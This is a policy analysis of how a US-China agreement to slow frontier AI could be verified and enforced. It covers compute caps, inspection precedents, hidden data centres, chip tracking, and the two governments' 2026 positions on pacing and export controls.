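| 7.6 months | 3 times looser | 9 times | 27 times |
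| 12 months | 2 times looser | 4 times | 8 times |

To hold capability steady at the middle rate, the treaty's members would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²² within three years. They would then have to monitor many smaller projects that the first version of the treaty did not cover.

The cap might itself slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers test many of their ideas in large training runs. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. If a cap eliminated that share, N would rise to about 76 months, and the cap would be only 1.4 times looser after three years. How long a fixed cap stays useful depends heavily on the size of this share, for which there is little evidence.

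### What nuclear and chemical inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors also start with objects that are hard to make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear sites and materials, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations with visits, seals and cameras. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a similar system for a very simple AI agreement, a limit on the gigawatts of new data centres that the United States and China may build. Inspectors would hardly have to look inside the data centres. But the limit would become less effective over time, because better chips get more compute from each gigawatt and better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

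China already has some experience of inspection. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA works there alongside Chinese regulators. The agency inspects civilian facilities that Beijing chose to offer, but an AI treaty might also have to cover military data centres.

Checking only what a country declares can miss a secret weapons programme, as it did in Iraq. During the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government secretly worked on nuclear weapons elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA then sought broader powers to look for undeclared nuclear work.

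Chemical inspectors have had more practice with private industry. Since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, they have visited commercial plants whose owners have trade secrets to protect. They can set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the treaty. Cankaya's sealed system would apply the same principle to computation. The convention's members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, but inspectors concluded that Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013. No member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country.

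AI is harder to inspect than nuclear or chemical weapons in one important respect. Uranium and nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory may find years later, but a finished computation leaves none unless someone recorded it at the time, so monitoring has to be continuous. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles is a useful model because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept a permanent watch at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar watch on the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world.

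*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that with enough preparation, AI would pose problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. It recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. But the preparation has to include a secure way to check chips, which engineers have not finished developing.

### Hidden sites

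Equipment in a declared data centre cannot reveal a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at finding hidden capacity, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. The table shows what they say outsiders could see of each site, and how long the site would take to reach two proposed limits at the full speed assumed earlier. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals would ban those above 10²⁷ FLOP.

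| Size in H100-equivalents | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |

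Real training runs use perhaps 40% of a chip's full speed, so training would take about two and a half times as long. Even so, 100 chips in a container could break MIRI's limit within a year. Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, at least at first, but they would be nearly useless for a limit of 10²⁴. The higher limit is easier to check but may permit models that are already dangerous. Better algorithms also reduce its advantage. At the middle rate of improvement, in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁷ today.

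The evidence on what satellites can find is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a deliberately hidden site would be harder for them to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect underwater data centres.

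Tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings. If the treaty's members tracked all new chips, inspectors would need to find only those that existed when the treaty began. Counting those would still be difficult. If inspectors found 98.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, which is the share given in *AI 2040*, about 300,000 would be missing, more than three times the estimated capacity of Horinger. The missing chips might belong to many owners and would wear out over time, so they would not be equivalent to one secret data centre of that size.

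The smuggled chips in China, perhaps a million of them, would be especially hard to count. Their owners have good reason to hide them from Washington, and Beijing would have to admit how many had entered the country. An amnesty for owners who registered their chips would probably improve the initial count more than better satellites would, although American officials would dislike rewarding smugglers.

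### Research that needs few chips

Inspectors cannot count ideas, such as new algorithms. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's plan feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. This reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of advanced AI knowledge and to keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A third participant replied that both governments would then learn of any such discovery, and each could secretly use it.

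Under the AI Futures Project's rule, companies must publish their algorithms. This would make honest researchers' work easier to follow, but a government could still keep its own best discovery secret while reading everyone else's.

People are the main source of evidence about secret research. If each participant has a 0.5% chance of reporting an illegal project in a given year, a project with 500 participants has a 92% chance of being exposed that year, while one with 50 has a 22% chance. Whistleblower programmes may therefore work well against a secret data centre, which needs builders, engineers and guards, but poorly against a small team of theorists.

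Biological research also needs relatively little equipment, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme after signing it. A treaty banning dangerous AI research would still stop companies from doing it openly and hiring large staffs for it, but neither government could be very confident that the other was obeying.

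### AI research inside permitted data centres

A monitored data centre could prove that it is running only an approved model and training nothing, but still be using that model to design its successor rather than to answer customers' questions. Cankaya regards this secret use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch. Measuring total compute and the share used for training would not reveal it, because an AI agent that improves a shop's software and one that improves a company's training code do similar work on similar chips.

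Cankaya would therefore keep evidence of every computation, so that the sealed system could examine what the model was asked to do. The parties would first have to define forbidden AI research, and the system would have to recognise it reliably. If it screened a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, someone would have to resolve 1,000 false alarms daily, many involving confidential software. If it flagged only the clearest cases, a company could avoid detection by dividing its research into tasks that each looked harmless.

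A limit on training would provide some protection even if inspectors could not recognise the research. AI systems that do research, like human researchers, have to test their ideas, and many of the important tests require training runs that inspectors can detect. A company might accumulate thousands of promising designs but would not know which worked at scale. Pacing proposals that depend on knowing which models help with AI research would be much harder to check between rival countries than inside one country, where embedded evaluators can read the code and question the staff.

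### What it would cost and when it could be ready

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly, so the work might take less time if either assumption proved too pessimistic. They expected checks on AI-enabled weapons to be limited even after five years, because armed forces would not let a rival examine them closely.

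Others are more optimistic. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) estimates that development in that plan would take one to two years. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, those limits would be $310 million and $31 million for a site with 100,000 of them. Nobody has yet built the system at that scale.

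Work on verification has reached the stage of small trials, and *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and repeated computations to check a single rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Such attacks are the right kind of test, but neither trial comes close to the conditions of a 100,000-chip data centre owned by a hostile government. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

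*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that if the two countries agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. So for now, the agreement that governments could check most easily would also cost companies and their customers the most. A freeze on new gigawatt-scale sites would cost less, be fairly easy to check, and give engineers time to finish the tools, but companies could still train new models on the chips they already have.

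## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree and comply

Inspectors are useful only if Washington and Beijing both want an agreement. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September 2026, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Neither government has publicly offered the other a pause, so he was predicting what Beijing would do, and the evidence for that prediction is mixed.

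### What Beijing says about controlling AI

Chinese leaders have long said that people must stay in control of AI. The phrase appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. He repeated it in July 2026 at the launch of the China-based World AI Cooperation Organization and in September at the White House, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Since the wording has hardly changed in three years, his repeating it is weak evidence that Chinese leaders have become more worried.

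Beijing's reaction to Mythos, Anthropic's model with dangerous hacking abilities, is better evidence. In the DigiChina forum of May 2026, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Beijing at first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access. It then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on practices for misuse, cyberattacks and crises. But the worry is mostly about American AI, and China could also respond by building an equivalent model.

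China already regulates AI more tightly than the US federal government does. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. An official safety framework, revised in 2025, lists loss of control among AI's risks. According to an article published by CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University, officials, academics and companies are rapidly building further rules. But the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, which an agreement on frontier training would have to cover. Beijing can make its companies obey, but it has not publicly used that power to slow their research.

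Abroad, China's proposals are largely about who makes the rules and who gets the technology. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that twenty-nine countries, not including the United States, signed the new organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai. Xi's speech at the launch stressed both openness and control, and many observers took the emphasis on openness as support for China's open-weight models. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di argues that Beijing should use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di does not speak for the government, but if Beijing shared Di's aim, it would resist any agreement that kept Chinese models out of foreign markets.

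### Would China accept limits?

Around the start of September, a post from China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set two conditions for talks with the United States. The two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington would have to show that any rules bound its own companies, for example through outside audits. The Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. The proposal is about as close as public Chinese statements have come to accepting limits, but it concerns particular dangerous abilities and would not necessarily slow AI development as a whole.

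The think tank is hopeful because the Communist Party's main interest is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten that. The think tank suspects that the Party trusts its control over Chinese laboratories and is more afraid of a hurried American laboratory. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, recommends showing Chinese officials what American investigators learned from the attack on Hugging Face. Beijing has also changed its mind before. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* recounts how China resisted a public declaration on human control of nuclear weapons before Xi agreed to one with Joe Biden in 2024.

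Other specialists doubt that shared fear will lead to much cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Lee expects Beijing to write guardrails while speeding up the use of AI agents, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways, so the two governments could sign the same sentence but understand it differently.

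There is good evidence of concern but little evidence of willingness to accept limits that require sacrifice. The nuclear declaration required China to give up very little, whereas a cap on frontier training could leave it permanently behind. Bessent may therefore be right, but nobody has tested his prediction by making an offer.

### How Beijing answered the call for pacing

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's 12 September essay two days later. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

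Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing technological hegemony. This appears to be a mistake, because the ministry used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay came out, about an American warning that Chinese companies were copying American models. The full statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), also offers constructive talks on equal terms and threatens countermeasures if Washington uses the copying dispute to suppress Chinese AI companies.

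The best Chinese objection came from Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He pointed out that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while seeking to hold China back. Amodei had written that his measures could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years, the period he considers most important.

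None of this rejects slowing down on equal terms. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei's who now works in Shenzhen, thought companies had reasons to exaggerate AI's dangers but said people should take the long-term risks seriously. The Global Times argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely.

Some Chinese developers also feel they have to race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu wrote that if he slowed his company's work, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Bessent gave much the same reason for not pausing. Liu also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely, so an American promise of restraint would not by itself reassure him.

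### What Washington wants

If China agreed to a pause, Bessent's argument against one would no longer apply, but Trump's still would, because he thinks "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent was describing an assurance game and Trump a prisoner's dilemma, as set out in the two tables at the start. By November, Bessent had moved closer to Trump's view, calling an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

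At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he then opposed. It was "any form of robust regulation" according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), but "globalist" regulation according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI at the APEC summit in China"). If he objects only to global regulators, he might still accept a deal between two governments. In both versions, though, he also opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology.

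His administration has been less hands-off in practice. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system, in effect licensing, that has grown up around a supposedly voluntary framework for frontier models. In June the government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*). The models were off the market for weeks. Washington can therefore stop a leading company quickly when it wants to. But it acted to keep the technology from foreigners, and Wang and Zhang saw the order as a Cold War tactic.

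Congress has found it easier to restrict China than to restrain American developers. The House passed its bill against remote access to chips, while on safety some members have demanded hearings about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the publication of the secret framework. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor can abandon it just as easily. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Chinese negotiators will remember this, and they know that Trump's term ends in January 2029.

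Public opinion is probably a smaller obstacle. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if those rules slowed development, and ABC News reports that concern about catastrophic risks grew in 2026. But Gallup did not ask people to suppose that China would not slow down. Voters who like safety rules might still punish a president who seemed to let China win.

### Do chip controls help or hurt?

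Supporters of export controls argue that China will not give up a race it expects to win. They say a deal becomes more attractive to China if the controls make it likely to lose, and that the United States should give up its advantage only as part of that deal. They add that the controls have been souring relations since 2022, so lifting them now would not restore China's trust. Opponents reply that Washington already has plenty of leverage and that trust is much scarcer. They acknowledge that relaxing the controls may not repair all the damage, but think it seems better than continuing them.

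The assurance game gives a way to compare the two effects. With the payoffs used earlier, China should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the United States will do the same. Suppose chip controls lower China's payoff from racing by *x* points, whatever the United States does. The threshold becomes (1 − *x*) ÷ 3, so if *x* is 0.4, it falls to 20%. Suppose also that China's confidence in American restraint was 40% before the controls. If the controls reduce that confidence to 25%, China should still hold back, but if they reduce it to 15%, they have prevented an agreement that was possible without them.

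This calculation assumes that the United States would lift the controls once both countries held back. If it kept them, as Amodei proposes, China would be 0.4 points worse off whether it raced or not, so its threshold would return to one in three and only the damage to trust would remain. Some leverage might survive in practice, since a chip shortage matters less to a country that is not racing, but it would be weak if Washington refused to negotiate over the controls.

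The controls also affect American incentives. If they raised America's payoff from racing by 0.4 points, the United States would need to be 47% confident that China would hold back, instead of 33%, before holding back itself. If they raised it by 2 points or more, the United States would do at least as well by racing even if it were certain that China would hold back.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in January, Beijing slowed the purchases because some officials feared dependence on American technology, according to Lee. AsiaOne reports that Bessent still saw few Chinese orders in November. Beijing would therefore probably concede little in return for more H200s. The overseas data centres that Chinese companies hurried to rent may matter more to Beijing, because they supply computing power that China cannot yet produce.

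Washington restricted those rentals three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The same rule required licences to export the best chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Beijing promised to take any countermeasures necessary. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports Guo's complaint that the restrictions went against the two countries' "common understandings". His complaint had some basis, because in October 2025 the two governments had pledged to avoid steps the other would regard as a major escalation.

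The meeting was friendly despite the tighter controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, and the presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Tighter controls evidently do not prevent agreements that require little of either side, but they might still prevent one that would require China to rely on American promises for years.

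It is also doubtful that Washington meant the rule as leverage. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens Beijing before such meetings, but it also describes a Commerce Department rushing to appear tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Nobody appears to have offered to relax the rule in return for limits on AI, and a threat works as leverage only if the other side knows what would end it. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks each control simply invites retaliation. On the evidence so far, the controls do more to protect America's lead than to make a deal more likely, though that could change if Washington said what it wanted in return for lifting them.

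### What would make compliance last

A government that has signed an agreement will keep asking whether secret cheating would pay. Let *g* be its gain if a secret project succeeds, *c* the chance that the other side catches it, *P* the penalty, *r* the amount by which the project raises the probability of catastrophe, and *D* the loss from a catastrophe. Cheating pays only when

(1 − *c*) × *g* > *c* × *P* + *r* × *D*.

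Suppose *g* is 4, *c* is 50% and *P* is 2. A leader who sees no danger in the project expects to gain 2 from cheating and lose 1, so cheating is worthwhile. If the leader believes the project would raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and *D* is 20 as before, the expected loss rises to 3 and cheating is no longer worthwhile. Fear of the same danger restrains a government even when inspectors would miss the violation. But that fear may fade after several quiet years, particularly if the agreement has prevented accidents.

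Fear and penalties may also be too weak to deter cheating when a country is close to superintelligence. With the fearful leader's figures, a 33% chance of detection is enough when *g* is 4. If success would bring lasting dominance worth 50, the chance would have to be about 92%. An agreement that works while AI is fairly weak could therefore fail when it matters most, unless inspections improve or the penalties become much larger.

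China's record on a 2015 promise shows how compliance can weaken over time. While American officials were preparing sanctions, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye later reported a drop in Chinese intrusions, although the drop had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The United States was by then imposing tariffs on China anyway, so Beijing may have had less to lose by breaking it.

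The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has lasted better. Members restrict trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a fund helps poorer members switch to substitutes. In 2018, scientists reported that someone was still making one of these chemicals, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. This was an easier case than AI, because substitutes existed and the chemicals gave no country a decisive military advantage. But a similar mix of incentives could help. Members of an AI agreement might receive a steady supply of chips for permitted uses and lose it if they cheated.

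An agreement would also have to include third countries. Chinese developers already rent chips in Southeast Asia, and American companies could move forbidden training to a friendly country that had not signed. China is gathering partners through the World AI Cooperation Organization and the United States through Pax Silica, and each could ask its partners to join. Withholding advanced chips from countries that refused would follow the example of the Montreal Protocol.

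Open-weight models are harder to address, because a ban on releasing them would mainly restrict China, while an exemption would let anyone build on models that the agreement was supposed to limit. Washington has so far chosen an exemption, leaving Chinese open-weight models out of its framework after American technology companies objected to restrictions. The Center for American Progress concludes that American models therefore face stricter rules in the United States than Chinese ones do. Beijing may be less attached to openness than it seems. Hsu (2026), in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, cites reports that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to top models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If the reports are true, both countries might agree to ban the release of weights for models above a shared danger threshold and allow it for models below.

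### Evidence that should change minds

Statements of concern are cheap, so the most useful evidence would be actions that cost a government something.

| What to watch | A binding deal looks likelier if | It looks less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules | Regulators delay a leading company's training run on safety grounds | New rules still cover only services offered to the public |
| American law | Congress limits the pace of American companies | Congress restricts China and overrides state safety laws |
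| Chip controls | Washington says which controls it would lift, and for what limits | It keeps tightening them without naming a price |
| China's demands | Beijing offers inspections in return for chips | It rejects inspections whatever it would receive |
| Open-weight models | Both governments block dangerous releases under the same test | Either allows the release of a model its own testers found dangerous |
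| A serious accident | The country responsible reports it and halts similar work | That country hides the accident or blames its rival |

The most informative step would be a specific American offer of a reciprocal slowdown, with inspections on both sides and some relief from chip controls. If Beijing refused even that, Bessent's prediction would look much stronger. If Beijing made a serious counter-offer, Bessent would need another reason not to slow down. Trump and Xi could discuss such an offer when they meet in Miami in mid-December, but neither has publicly suggested that they will.
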